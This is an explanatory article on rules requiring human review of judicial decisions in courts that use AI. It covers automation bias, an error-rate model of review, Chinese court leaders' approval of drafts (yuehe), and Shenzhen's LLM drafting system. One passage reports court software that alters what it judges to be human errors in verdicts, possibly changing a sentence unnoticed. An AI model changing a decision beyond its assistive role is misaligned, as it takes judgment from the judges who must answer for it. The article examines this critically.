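# Human Review Requirements for Judicial Decisions in Courts That Use AI

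## What it means to require human review of a judgment

A judgment is a court's formal decision in a case, normally with written reasons. It can transfer a house, settle where a child lives or send someone to prison, and other courts may later rely on it as a statement of the law. A review requirement is a rule that a human must check or approve a judgment, or an AI output that a judge used in making it, before the judgment takes effect. Some of these rules are far older than AI, but many are new because judges have begun to use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models write fluent text on request but sometimes invent a case or a quotation.

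The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), a Council of Europe body, surveyed 43 member states in October 2025. Of the 33 that answered, 46% confirmed that their courts used generative AI, mainly to summarise documents and help with editing, according to CEPEJ's *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025). *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) cites a survey of 112 US federal judges, more than 60% of whom used at least one AI tool. Some courts also use an older kind of software that gives the judge a risk score, a statistical estimate of the chance that a defendant will miss court or reoffend.

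The new rules make similar demands. CEPEJ wants judges to review all AI output thoroughly before using it in a decision. Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026) reports that Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI in England, expects the responsible judge to review, verify and approve every output. It is less clear how much checking is enough. Williams, who works at a New York appeals court, read all the state's rules and guidance on AI for lawyers, litigants and judges. He found instructions to review AI output nearly everywhere, but no explanation of how to do it.

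### Who checks whom

"Human review" covers three arrangements, and an argument for one of them can fail for another.

Most AI rules envisage a judge checking a machine's output, which may be a summary of the file, a list of precedents, a risk score or a complete draft judgment. The judge has authority over the case and can override the machine, and under the CEPEJ guidelines she need not explain why. Some mistakes are harder to find than others. She can check a quotation by looking up its source, but as Williams points out, only someone who does the research again will find a binding precedent that the draft leaves out. A judge who has read the file and heard the parties may remember an argument that the draft omits, but she loses this advantage if she has read only an AI summary of the file.

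A superior may instead review a judge's draft, whether or not the court uses AI. China Justice Observer's *Chinese Judges Shall Undergo Review and Approval Before Rendering Judgments* (2018) describes how Chinese court leaders (a court's president, vice-presidents and division heads) have long had to approve draft judgments. They could alter a draft or have the judge rewrite it, even if they had not heard the case. Anyone who can change the result shares in deciding the case, and such a reviewer often has more experience than the judge but knows less about the case.

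Court staff or an independent reader may also check a document before the court releases it. They don't decide who should win. They use a checklist to confirm that the defendant received the papers, the sum matches the contract, and the cited cases exist. This kind of check suits default judgments, which a claimant wins because the defendant did not respond. But it seems to miss some defects. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports an audit of 188 debt cases in which a Los Angeles court had granted default judgment, and 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment.

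An appeal differs from all of these because it comes after the judgment, goes to a higher court, and happens only if a party asks. Review before release happens whether or not anyone complains, usually without the parties present. A recent South African dispute over two children's schooling shows why the timing matters. An acting judge issued a judgment in which at least 11 citations were fictitious or materially inaccurate. The appeal judges noticed this but upheld his order. Had nobody appealed, the citations might have stood. Nzimande (2026), in *Judges under AI scrutiny*, argues from this case that a judgment needs to be checked before it takes effect, because other courts will read and cite it whatever happens to the parties. The argument is even stronger for default judgments, since a defendant who never answered the claim is unlikely to appeal.

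### Deciding first and drafting first

A judge can reach her own decision and then consult AI to test her reasoning or improve her wording, or she can start from the AI's draft and change whatever looks wrong. Birss, who had ChatGPT write part of a judgment in 2023, took the first approach. By his own account in Legal Cheek, he already knew the answer and could recognise an acceptable one. Quebec's courts have a similar rule. Their judges may have AI correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, but not formulate the reasons for a decision, according to Global News' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning*.

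A judge who decides first does not have to do all the writing. In ITWeb's *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, a lawyer recalls assisting the arbitrator in a 1999 South African arbitration (a private alternative to a trial). The arbitrator set out his views of the dispute, and the lawyer wrote the first draft from them. The losing side complained that the arbitrator had delegated his decision, but the Supreme Court of Appeal disagreed because the parties had agreed to such assistance. Williams reports that a committee advising the New York courts takes the similar view that a judge may delegate drafting to AI, but not judgment.

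Whether a judge decides before or after seeing the AI's draft also determines whether anyone can later tell how much the draft influenced her. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) follows a standard experimental design in which people give their own answer, see the AI's advice and then answer again. The difference between the two answers shows how far the advice moved them. A judge who starts from a draft has no first answer to compare, so nobody, including the judge, can say with confidence what she would have decided without it. However, deciding first takes time, and courts often buy the software to save time.

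### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine missed. A judge shows it when she signs a draft that dismisses a claim as too late, although the dates in the file show it was on time. She also shows it when she doesn't look for missing documents because a program meant to flag them has raised no flag. Green (2021) reviewed the research in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and concluded that training and explicit instructions to verify do not eliminate the tendency.

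Anchoring is the influence of a first figure or answer on a later judgment, even when it should carry no weight. Suppose a judge would award €20,000 in damages on her own, but she opens a draft that proposes €50,000. She checks every line, finds the sum too high and settles on €35,000. Despite her checking, she started from the draft's figure and did not move far enough from it. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) notes that experiments with invented cases have found anchoring in professional judges. It can happen without AI, since a figure pencilled in by a superior could have the same effect.

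Deciding before seeing the AI's answer probably gives a judge some protection from anchoring, but not full protection. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) models when AI advice is worth having, and includes an anchoring effect only where the user sees the AI's answer before making her own judgment. Green doubts most remedies but considers a preliminary decision promising. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), however, pathologists who already had their own estimate still moved about halfway towards the AI's figure on average. Some of that movement may have been sensible, because good advice deserves some weight, and we can't tell from the average alone how much was sound correction and how much was anchoring.

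It is unclear how far these tendencies affect real courts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed the field studies of risk scores, most of them American, and found no sign of over-reliance; judges often overrode the scores. But this finding may not apply to AI-drafted decisions. A judge given a risk score must still read the file, whereas a finished draft replaces much of the reading and nearly all of the writing.

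### Four reasons for review

Courts and rule-makers defend human review on four grounds: someone must be responsible for the judgment, people have a right to be heard by a judge, a reviewer will catch errors, and the public will trust the result. The hypothetical case of a reviewer who reads every draft carefully and never catches a mistake shows how far these grounds are independent of each other.

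If a judge has to approve the text, she remains responsible for it and cannot blame the software, and the parties know who answers for it. Williams makes the same point about lawyers who certify their filings. By signing, a lawyer takes personal responsibility, but her signature does not show whether she was right to rely on the tool. Green objects that such rules can put the blame on a person with little control over the system, while the vendor and the officials who chose it escape blame. CEPEJ partly answers this objection by asking the state to pay for harm that AI errors in its courts cause. Review by a superior raises a different difficulty, since two people may shape the judgment while only one of them signs it.

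The right to be heard by a judge also survives, provided the judge considers the case. In the South African schooling case, Judge Ingrid Opperman wrote that if "the true decision-maker was a machine", the judgment would have breached the constitutional right to a fair hearing before a court, ITWeb reports. A judge who considers the case and then agrees with a flawed draft has still judged it, if badly, unlike one who signs the draft without reading it. The right to be heard therefore supports having a judge check a machine's work, but it counts against letting a superior who never met the parties overrule the judge who did.

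Public trust is an awkward justification for a review that is assumed not to catch errors. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI* quotes a UN expert who says judges worry that AI could damage public trust through mistakes and by subverting the right to trial by a human judge. A useless review might calm that worry for years, as long as nobody measured how well it worked. Green calls this a false sense of security, because the human check makes people comfortable with a tool they would otherwise have refused. Trust of that kind reflects public opinion and is not much of a reason to require review.

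If a court wants only to have a human judge responsible for each decision, it can do so by making sure that a named judge really decides. If the court also promises fewer mistakes, it needs evidence about how the review performs.

### When review lowers the error rate

Whether review makes judgments more accurate depends on three quantities. Let *e* be the share of drafts that are wrong before review, *d* the share of those wrong drafts that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of right drafts that the reviewer spoils, say by striking out a sound argument. Then:

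**final error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f**

The first term in the formula represents the wrong drafts that reviewers miss, and the second represents the right drafts that reviewers make wrong. The formula applies whether a program or a judge wrote the draft.

Whether review reduces errors depends partly on how many drafts are wrong to begin with. In a hypothetical example, a reviewer corrects 60% of wrong drafts and introduces errors into 2% of right ones. If 100 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, 40 remain wrong after review and the reviewer introduces errors into 18 of the other 900, so the error rate falls from 10% to 5.8%. If only 20 of the 1,000 are wrong, 8 remain wrong and the reviewer introduces errors into about 20 of the other 980, so the error rate rises from 2% to about 2.8%, even though the reviewer is just as accurate as before.

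The two effects cancel out when *e* = *f*/(*d* + *f*), which is about 3.2% here, and review helps when *e* is higher. A detection rate of 60% may be too high. In an experiment cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of planted errors. If *d* is halved to 30%, the break-even point rises to 6.25%.

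| Wrong drafts before review | After review, d = 60% | After review, d = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.8% | 3.4% |
| 5% | 3.9% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 5.8% | 8.8% |
| 20% | 9.6% | 15.6% |

*Illustrative figures, with f = 2% throughout.*

This means that as software or judges improve and *e* falls, a review that was once worthwhile can start to do harm. Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of the errors, because rare errors are easy to overlook. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of AI summaries of clinical notes, with invented content in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45%. Errors at these rates are hard to notice in any one summary but add up over thousands.

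A court can reduce *f*, however, by choosing what the reviewer does. Checking whether a cited case exists will hardly ever turn a correct draft into a wrong one, so it is worth doing even when invented citations are rare. Reconsidering the size of an award is riskier, since the second opinion can be worse than the first. By this reasoning, adding staff who follow a checklist is safer than adding a superior with broad discretion, although the staff will catch fewer kinds of error.

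Urging reviewers to be more suspicious is a poor substitute, because suspicion tends to raise *d* and *f* together. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports this trade-off in AI systems that check other AI systems' work. When the checkers saw a detailed record of how an answer was produced, they missed no errors, compared with 1.4% without it, but they rejected 60% of correct answers instead of 39%. That trade-off is worthwhile only if a missed error is about fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm. A human judge who queries a correct passage, looks it up and leaves it alone may lose only time. Her false alarm adds to *f* only when she changes the passage for the worse.

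All of this assumes that somebody can tell a wrong draft from a right one. That is easy when the error is an invented citation, but there may be no agreed answer when the draft gives a prison sentence of four years and another judge would have given three. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi confined their review to risk scores partly because the legal correctness of an opinion is hard to measure. Nobody can put a value on *e*, *d* or *f* for decisions of that sort, so no court can test a claim that review makes them more accurate.

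## China's approval of draft judgments by court leaders

Chinese court leaders read and corrected judges' drafts for decades before any court used AI. The Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, began to restrict the practice in 2010 and formally ended most of it in 2015. Since 2023 it has brought much of it back as yuehe, which means "read and check".

### How approval worked

In China, one judge hears a simple case alone, and a panel hears the others. Under the older practice, whoever heard the case drafted the judgment and passed it to the head of their division, such as the criminal or civil division. If needed, the draft then went to the court's president. According to China Justice Observer, these leaders checked the facts, the evidence, the law, the result and the wording. They could amend the draft or send it back, and they decided whether the court could serve it on the parties.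 A litigant had to convince both the judge in the courtroom and superiors who never appeared there, according to China Justice Observer's *Why Is the Judicial Accountability System the Cornerstone of China's Judicial System* (2018).

No statute provided for the practice, including the laws on procedure and court organisation. The Supreme People's Court recognised it in its own rules of 1981 and 2002, according to *院庭长审判监管权的机制与动因* (Fan Chuanming, 2024), an article on how and why court leaders supervise judges. Formally, a leader who disagreed with a panel could only suggest that it reconsider, or send the case to the adjudication committee, a group of leaders and senior judges who decide cases by vote. A 1999 reform plan barred leaders from changing a panel's decision on their own.

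A court could not issue a judgment without a leader's signature, and that leader also ran the division or court where the judges worked. Fan concludes that these two facts turned leaders' power to comment into a power to veto. They also explain how leaders came to rewrite judgments even when the rules did not let them.

### Why courts kept it and why critics objected

One defence of approval rests on the constitution, which gives the power to judge to the courts. China Justice Observer explains that judicial independence in China therefore means the independence of the court, and that individual judges share their power with their superiors. On this view, a president who corrects a draft is not interfering, because the president acts for the same court. Chen Yue'ou (2025), in *论我国审判机关活动中的民主集中制原则*, gives this defence a firmer basis in democratic centralism, the principle that members discuss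 a question and then follow the collective decision. The constitution applies this principle to all state bodies. Chen argues that it also governs how a court works internally, though it must be read together with the court's duty to judge independently. Other scholars doubt that it reaches so far. Even if Chen is right, the constitutional argument doesn't establish that a leader who missed the hearing should be the one to exercise the court's power.

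The other, practical defence was that for a long time after 1949 many judges had poor training and some had poor ethics, so an experienced court president could stop a wrong or unfair judgment before it reached the parties. Because this defence is about accuracy, it weakens as judges learn more law and make fewer errors.

Critics of approval by court leaders objected that a leader who missed the hearing had not seen whether witnesses hesitated or contradicted themselves. They also objected that the judge who signed a wrong judgment was held responsible for it, even though a leader who had changed the result usually was not. Writers in Chinese law journals were already debating the practice in 1980 and 1981. Some called for an end to it, while others insisted that it was entirely lawful.

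### The judicial responsibility system

From 2010 the Supreme People's Court encouraged court leaders to hear cases themselves, and a 2013 pilot scheme stopped them from signing judgments in cases they had not heard. The Supreme People's Court then introduced a wider reform, the judicial responsibility system, under the slogan that those who hear a case should decide it and be responsible for the decision.

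The Supreme People's Court (2015) set out the details in opinions, which are policy documents that direct lower courts. A judge who hears a case alone signs the judgment. Panel members sign in turn, and the court can issue the judgment once all of them have signed. Leaders no longer review or sign judgments in cases they did not hear, unless the adjudication committee decided the case. They may not even indicate which outcome they favor in such a case, except in that committee or in the professional judges' meeting, where judges advise each other on points of law.

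In return, judges are responsible for the quality of their cases for life. However, a judge can be punished for a wrong judgment only if she broke the law deliberately, or if her gross negligence led to a wrong judgment with serious consequences. She is not liable if a court later reverses her because of new evidence, or because she read the law in a way that she can reasonably explain.

The 2015 opinions also addressed the complaint that judges were held responsible for changes made by other people. If a panel wants to dismiss a claim and the adjudication committee wrongly orders it to allow the claim, the committee members who voted with the majority are liable and the panel is not. If the committee instead backs a panel's mistake, both are liable. A panel that hides important evidence from the committee is responsible for the result. Leaders can also be liable for neglecting or misusing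 their power to supervise, but again only if they acted deliberately or with gross negligence and the wrong judgment had serious consequences.

The 2015 opinions applied only to pilot courts. The Supreme People's Court (2018) issued further opinions to courts nationwide, this time forbidding leaders to approve cases in disguise, for example through oral instructions. It also told judges to record any interference in the online case system and report it to the court above. Some leaders had probably continued to approve cases, since the Supreme People's Court saw a need for the ban and admitted that some places had not carried out the reform properly.

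Other evidence on how far the reform went is mixed. The Supreme People's Court sent inspectors to nine provinces in late 2018 and reported in *关于2018年司法改革督察情况的通报* (2018) that the new way of working had taken initial shape. In the same notice, it praised new kinds of supervision, including Henan's monitoring of six categories of case from filing to final evaluation and Hebei's list of seven compulsory checks. Ding Lianghua (2024), in *法官责任的层次及展开*, concludes that courts fairly fully achieved the goal of letting those who hear cases decide them, but had more trouble making those who decide answer for their decisions.

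### The four types of cases

The 2015 opinions left leaders with a role in four types of cases:

- disputes involving large groups of people that may affect social stability;
- difficult and complex cases with a major effect on society;
- cases in which the judgment may conflict with those of the same court or a higher one in similar cases;
- cases in which someone has reported the judge for breaking the law.

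In these cases a leader may ask the judge or panel to report on the case's progress and their proposed result. The 2018 opinions added that leaders may read the file, attend the hearing and set a deadline for the report. A leader who disagrees may refer the case to the professional judges' meeting or the adjudication committee, but may not change the decision or force the judges to accept the leader's view. The court must record in the case file and on its online platform when the leader intervened, what the leader suggested and what resulted.

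Finder and Papagianneas, in *Guidance on the Special Handling of Four Types of Cases*, describe all four types as politically or socially sensitive. That description fits a mass protest over unpaid wages better than a conflict with earlier judgments, which can arise in an ordinary contract dispute. In November 2021 the Supreme People's Court issued new guidance on the four types. According to Fan, it allowed courts to supervise many other cases in the same way, including those over very large sums and those in which the judges proposed a death sentence, an acquittal or a sentence below the legal minimum. Fan sees this as a first step back towards general approval of draft judgments by court leaders.

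The system depended largely on judges to report their own cases. Many had a reason not to, because courts assessed them on how many cases they closed, and they could not close a supervised case until a leader signed off on it. Fan cites an estimate from a court newspaper that courts marked only about 2% of cases as belonging to the four types. We can't tell how many they should have marked, but the incentive not to report suggests it was more.

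### Which drafts yuehe covers

In 2023 the Supreme People's Court began to promote yuehe, the review of draft judgments by court leaders, as part of a campaign to modernise trial management. It said the earlier reform had left judges with too few constraints and reduced leaders' legal duties to a formality. In its words, leaders were unwilling, afraid or unable to supervise, and judgments had become worse and less consistent.

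The court then issued a guiding opinion on yuehe, which Fan dates to early 2024 in one article and to 2023 in another. According to Fan, the opinion divides cases into two groups. In the first, leaders must read the draft before the court prints it. This group includes the four types, cases that courts supervise in the same way, and many others that courts select by the kind of dispute, the judge who handled it or the level of the court. In the second group, leaders read a random sample and any drafts that judges submit voluntarily, and the court issues the rest without leaders reading them. A court can move a category of cases into the first group if judgments in that category attract too many appeals, reversals or complaints.

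The division head, or an authorised deputy, normally reads the drafts in simple cases on which the judges agree. More difficult ones go higher. Fan, in *审判管理的运行体系和制度逻辑* (2024), gives the arrangement in one city's court:

| Reader | Drafts |
|---|---|
| Division head or authorised deputy | Cases outside the four types, a random sample of at least 10%, and drafts that judges submit themselves |
| Vice-president or similar leader | The four types, cases with serious disagreement about the law, especially complex cases, and cases that a higher court sent back after a division head had read the draft |
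| President | Cases of national or citywide importance, and cases that a higher court sent back after a vice-president had read the draft |

Division heads and vice-presidents in this court may also send a draft to someone more senior when they think it necessary. If a higher court sends a case back after a leader has read the draft, someone more senior than that leader reads the next draft, so missing an error has consequences for the reviewer too.

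Yuehe does not cover every case because there are too many. Chinese courts took in 45.574 million cases in 2023, up 15.6% from the year before, according to the Supreme People's Court (2024). In Guangdong, the average judge closed about 246 cases in 2017. A division head with ten such judges would face about ten cases every working day. Many cases end without a full judgment, but even so, the head could not read every draft carefully and also hear cases, though reading one in ten would be manageable.

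The leader reads the finished draft on the court's online platform and can call for the file or ask the judges to report on the hearing and their deliberations. According to Fan, leaders consider whether the procedure was proper, the reasoning adequate, the law correct, the result consistent with other judgments and the order easy to enforce. They also consider whether the judgment will have good legal, political and social effects. Anyone with the file can check whether an order is enforceable, but not what political effect a judgment will have, and a leader who asks for changes on political grounds is deciding part of the case.

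In 2024, Fan described yuehe as still changing, and the Supreme People's Court had encouraged local courts to write their own detailed rules. What a judge has to submit therefore probably varies by court.

### When judge and leader disagree

In yuehe, the review of draft judgments, court leaders may correct a draft's wording but may not change the decision. If they disagree with the decision, they can ask the judges to reconsider, or send the case to the professional judges' meeting or the adjudication committee. The judges must follow the adjudication committee's decision, but the meeting's advice is not binding. Under the 2018 opinions, a panel that departs from the meeting's majority view must mark this in the case system, give reasons and ask leaders to supervise the case.

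Scholars disagree about whether yuehe amounts to the old approval. Wan Yi, whose article Fan cites, thinks it does not, because the leader only checks the decision and cannot replace it. Long Zongzhi argues that yuehe changes the slogan of the responsibility system, since those who hear the case still decide it, but their judgment has no legal effect until an administrator has reviewed it. Fan sides with Wan on how the rules allocate power but points out that the court cannot print the judgment until the leader agrees. He thinks this gives leaders an outright veto, which is stronger than any power they had over the four types of cases. The platform also sends them the drafts automatically, so a judge can no longer avoid review by failing to report her case.

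If a panel wants to award a worker compensation and the division head asks it to reconsider, the panel may keep its decision, in which case the division head can take the matter to the committee. The panel may instead sign a new draft that rejects the claim. If that judgment is wrong, the 2015 rules seem to hold the panel responsible because it reached and signed the decision. The division head would be liable only for deliberate or grossly negligent misuse of supervision. The rules protect a panel that the committee formally overrules, but they give much less protection to one that yields to a request from the person who assesses its work.

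The records are similarly uneven. Courts must normally publish the adjudication committee's decision and reasons in the judgment. When leaders supervise one of the four types of cases, the record of what they did goes into the file and onto the platform instead. Fan does not mention a separate rule on what courts must record when a leader reads an ordinary draft under yuehe. A full record would need to include the judges' first draft and the leader's comments, because without them nobody could later tell whether the leader had corrected an error or introduced one.

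### The court's defence and Fan's explanation

Supporters of yuehe in the courts call it the quickest and cheapest way to supervise judges and correct mistakes internally. They have some grounds for this, because a leader who spots a wrong sum in a draft can have it corrected the same day, whereas an appeal could take months.

The courts also insist that yuehe differs from the old approval and leaves the responsibility system in place. Fan thinks they choose their words carefully to avoid the old criticisms. But he doesn't see yuehe as a simple return to the past, because every judgment needed a leader's signature before 2013 and now only some do.

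His own explanation is that Chinese courts repeatedly give judges more power, worry that they have lost control, and then tighten supervision. He finds this pattern around 1999, around 2010 and from 2023. The methods change each time, but courts have kept the idea that leaders should be able to step in before a judgment is issued.

Fan attributes the persistence of approval by court leaders to the demands placed on them. Higher courts and local Party and government bodies assess leaders on matters such as social stability. The leaders break these targets into smaller ones for each judge, such as a limit on how many of that judge's cases are appealed. Supervising cases before judgment lets leaders apply official policy to difficult cases and keeps the power to set new legal standards with the court rather than the individual judge. Fan also quotes Jiang Bixin, whom he describes as a writer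 with experience of managing trials and who is sympathetic to the leaders. Jiang says the judge has the power, but the pressure ultimately falls on the court president, who may not take part in the decision.

An official whom Fan interviewed gave a similar reason for yuehe. He said that more of the court's judges now had law degrees, and that the younger ones had no trouble with the legal side of a judgment but had yet to learn how to think about its political and social effects. This is quite different from the older argument that leaders must correct judges who do not know the law. Fan interviewed only a small number of court managers, so the official's view may not be typical.

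Changes in public access to judgments may also have contributed. Fan argues that courts could reduce their internal supervision of judges as they published more of their work, and that this reversed when they restricted publication from 2023. The restriction may have eased since. In late 2024, Global Times reported that the number of new judgments online had risen by 99.8%, and that the Supreme People's Court planned to improve disclosure under its reform plan for 2024–28. If Fan is right, continued growth in publication should reduce the pressure for yuehe.

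### Does approval reduce errors?

In defending yuehe, officials assume that judgments got worse after the earlier reform, that reduced supervision by leaders caused the decline, and that more supervision will improve judgments. Fan finds all three assumptions unproven. Several of the managers he interviewed doubted that giving judges more power had lowered quality, and one thought that both quality and speed had improved. As far as Fan's evidence shows, both these managers and the officials who blamed the reform were giving their impressions.

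In July 2024 the Supreme People's Court announced that 23 of its 26 measures of court performance had improved on the year before. But it had introduced a new system of measures at about the same time as yuehe, and judges' assessments depended on the results. One manager told Fan that courts had produced the good figures by controlling how many cases they registered. Something similar may have happened after an earlier set of measures came in. The national index of case quality rose from 82.92 in 2007 to 87.26 in 2010, although nobody was using yuehe at the time.

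Neither of Fan's articles compares reversal rates for judgments with and without a leader's approval. A simple comparison would mislead because leaders read the hardest cases, and higher courts probably reverse more of those. The random samples offer a better test. A court could take a category of similar cases, have leaders read a random tenth of the drafts, and compare how often those judgments and the rest are later reversed. This test would also be imperfect because higher courts hear only appealed cases and may themselves be wrong. But it would take little extra work, since courts already draw the samples.

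Research on adjudication committees offers limited evidence of how often senior review changes a decision. Fan cites two studies which found that committees usually agreed with the panel and seldom changed its decision. The share of all drafts that reviewers change, *ed* + (1 − *e*)*f* in the earlier formula, combines their corrections with their new mistakes. A low share could mean that the panels made few errors or that the committees missed them, and it doesn't show how many of the changes were improvements.

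Approval may also affect how carefully judges work. A judge who expects a leader to read her draft might check it more closely, or she might leave the checking to the leader. Fan worries about the second possibility. He notes that panels may send a case to the committee to escape blame for the result, and he cites researchers who call the committee a "black hole" of judicial responsibility. When this happens, review adds a reader but makes the first decision less careful, so *e* rises.

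### Software that flags unusual judgments

Consistency with similar cases is a large part of what court leaders check, and software can do some of this checking. At first, judges did it themselves. China Justice Observer describes rules that required a judge to search her court's earlier judgments in similar cases. If her proposed decision matched them, she could go ahead. If she wanted to depart from them, or found that they contradicted each other, the matter could go to the adjudication committee. The 2018 opinions required a written search report where the law was in dispute or the court risked deciding similar cases differently.

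Under the same opinions, courts were to develop systems that flag unusual results, with the aim of moving from level-by-level approval to continuous monitoring of every judge. The opinions also proposed software that would recognise the four types of cases and alert leaders when a judge had failed to report one.

Fan describes a court that built a model from earlier judgments in similar cases. The model gives an expected outcome for the new case, and the system issues a warning when the judge's draft differs substantially from it. Other courts build guidance into each stage of the online process. If a judge departs from that guidance, the system sends an alert and a court leader may step in. These systems check the judge's work, whereas most rules on judicial AI have people check the AI's output.

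If courts usually give about three years for a certain kind of theft and a judge drafts a sentence of eighteen months, the system flags the draft. The judge may have overlooked a previous conviction, or the model may not have accounted for the defendant returning the money and turning himself in. The software can show only that the sentence is unusual, so someone who knows the case must find out why. If the usual sentence is too harsh, the system will not flag drafts that repeat it, and a judge who drafts the right sentence will have to explain her decision.

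An alert like this can also act as an anchor. The leader sees that the draft is abnormal before reading the reasons for it, and the judge learns what the court expects before she has to defend her proposed sentence. Fan argues that under the current assessment system, judges who want to avoid blame and save time will normally keep to the established standard. Some courts' platforms record a judge's every click and use different colours to mark judges who miss their targets. She may therefore change the sentence to three years before any leader has looked at it. The court's statistics would then show greater consistency, whether or not the original sentence was right.

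Fan does not report how often such systems raise false alarms or miss real errors. The Supreme People's Court's 2022 opinions on AI adopted the assistive principle, under which AI may support a judge but never decide in her place. An alert complies with the wording of this principle because the judge can still refuse to change her draft. But under the guiding opinion on yuehe, courts may also exempt a category of cases from compulsory review if "intelligent assistance" or similar tools already keep its judgments consistent. The judge still decides those cases, but no leader reads her draft before it is issued unless she submits it or the court samples it.

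## Shenzhen's AI-drafted judgments and the judge's duty to confirm them

If no court leader reads a draft judgment, the judge who signs it is the last person to check it before the parties receive it. In Shenzhen, a large city in southern China, a language model may have written the reasons in that draft. The city's courts have used an AI drafting system since 28 June 2024. AsiaNews' *A Shenzhen tribunali più efficienti con l'AI* describes the system as China's first judicial assistant built on large language models that specialise in law.

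### From filing to draft judgment

The Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court started the project in 2023, when its judges had more cases than they could comfortably handle and ChatGPT had just shown what language models could do. It worked with a Chinese AI company and released eleven judges from other duties to help design the software. This history comes from *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026), an article by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (第一财经). Its main source is Liu Zhuang, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong who interviewed about twenty Shenzhen judges and developers in the second half of 2024.

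The developers took an existing Chinese language model and trained it further on statutes, published judgments, legal scholarship and answers from an internal service where judges ask legal questions. At first judges could use it only in civil and commercial cases, but they can now use it in criminal and administrative cases too. According to AsiaNews, it supports 85 court procedures, from filing a case to preparing documents.

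Before the hearing, the software summarises the facts from the claim, the defence and the evidence, lists the issues in dispute, and suggests questions for the judge to ask. The court considers these questions most useful for inexperienced judges. Once the judge has reached a preliminary decision, the software drafts reasons for it, and the judge revises them and completes the judgment. In 2026 the court added an agent, a program that plans its own steps, which answers judges' questions based on the case file.

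Liu expects this order of work (the judge decides, the model drafts, the judge revises) to last at least ten years. One reason is that language models cannot yet assess evidence well enough to establish the facts, though that may change sooner than he expects. His other reason is that the judicial responsibility system requires those who decide a case to answer for it, which would still be true if the models improved.

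The Shenzhen court told a provincial government meeting in February 2025 that judges review, amend and decide at every stage. The judge must therefore confirm the summary of the facts and the list of issues as well as the final text.

### What deciding first leaves open

Shenzhen's method resembles Birss's in England. It gives some protection against anchoring, since the model writes reasons for the result the judge has chosen and does not propose one. If the platform keeps each judge's preliminary decision, the AI's reasons and the final judgment, the court can also count how often judges changed their minds.

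But by the time the judge decides, she has seen the model's summary of the facts and its list of issues. Suppose a lender sues for 80,000 yuan, and the borrower replies that he has repaid 30,000 in cash and attaches a photo of a handwritten receipt. The summary omits the receipt and lists only the interest rate as disputed, so none of the suggested questions concerns the repayment. The judge awards the full 80,000, and the model writes good reasons for it. When she checks those reasons, every statute exists and every sum adds up. She will find the mistake only if she goes back to the file or the borrower insists on the point in court.

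In this example, the judge's most important check is the first one, comparing the summary with the file. It also takes the most time, because she must read the documents herself, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

Liu has a different worry, which he and his fellow researchers call the "echo of bias". The model selects and organises information into an argument for whatever the judge has already decided. If she is wrong, this may strengthen her mistake, and she also loses the chance to find it by writing out her own reasons. A judge who struggles to explain why a contract is void may realise that it is valid, but a model can produce fluent reasons for either conclusion. Deciding first therefore makes the judge less likely to adopt the model's error, but possibly more likely to keep her own. Liu says the evidence is not yet good enough to confirm this. If he is right, a court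 could not conclude that its judges' first decisions were sound just because they almost never changed their minds after reading the draft.

Liu is less worried about invented citations. The system looks up the law in an official database before it writes, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. He says the reasons in a Chinese judgment cannot cite earlier cases, so the model mostly needs to find the right statute and hardly ever makes one up. He bases this on what judges told him and gives no count. The argument is still plausible, and it suggests that Shenzhen's experience is a poor guide for countries where judgments depend on precedent. The model could still make the subtler error of quoting a real statute that does not apply to the case.

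Many judges resisted the system at first because they had to learn a new way of working, but most changed their minds after trying it. A senior judge who handles complicated company cases told Liu that he could overlook a detail even after writing down all the facts, but the AI would not. Judges who handle small loans were less interested because their cases need little reasoning. Some judges found the system weak in the most complex cases, although others who hear company cases disagreed.

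By June 2026 the system had assisted with more than 600,000 cases, according to 第一财经. This total presumably includes cases in which the judge used only the summary, so we can't infer from it how many judgments the model drafted. The Supreme People's Court has built the system into its national case-handling platform and is testing it in 23 courts, in 11 provinces by AsiaNews's count, before a general rollout.

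### Article 5 and the right to decline

The national rule behind Shenzhen's practice is the assistive principle, in Article 5 of the Supreme People's Court's *The Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Judges make all judicial decisions, and AI may never decide in their place, however far the technology advances. Its output is only a reference for people who judge cases or supervise judges. Whoever decides a case bears the responsibility. All users may decline to use a court's AI or stop using it at any time.

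Article 5 establishes who makes the decision, but not how carefully a judge must check an AI draft. The same opinions encourage courts to develop AI that generates documents, reviews evidence and finds similar cases. A judge who reads an AI draft for two minutes and signs it has formally made the decision herself. To find her at fault, a court would probably have to rely on the ordinary rules on gross negligence and serious consequences described earlier.

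It is also unclear how free judges were to work without the software. Earlier in 2022, Chen's South China Morning Post report, *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system*, relayed the Supreme People's Court's claim that AI had a role in every verdict. The claim came from Xu Jianfeng, director of the court's information centre, who wrote that the system connected to every working judge's desk. It screened cases for references, recommended laws, drafted documents and altered what it identified as human errors in a verdict. Xu also wrote that AI had cut judges' average workload by more than a third.

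The software could have a role in every verdict even if judges have a right to decline its help, provided it works in the background. A judge can ignore the laws it recommends and write her own reasons while it still scans her draft for mistakes. Correcting a misspelt name is unobjectionable, but if the software changes the length of a prison sentence and the judge does not notice, AI has decided part of the case. Chen's description is broad enough to cover both kinds of change.

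It is unclear whether judges at that time had to give reasons for rejecting the AI's advice. The 2022 opinions do not require this, but a judge can face a similar demand when the 2018 rules require her to write a search report on similar cases. If software selects those cases, explaining why she departs from them in effect means explaining why she departs from the software.

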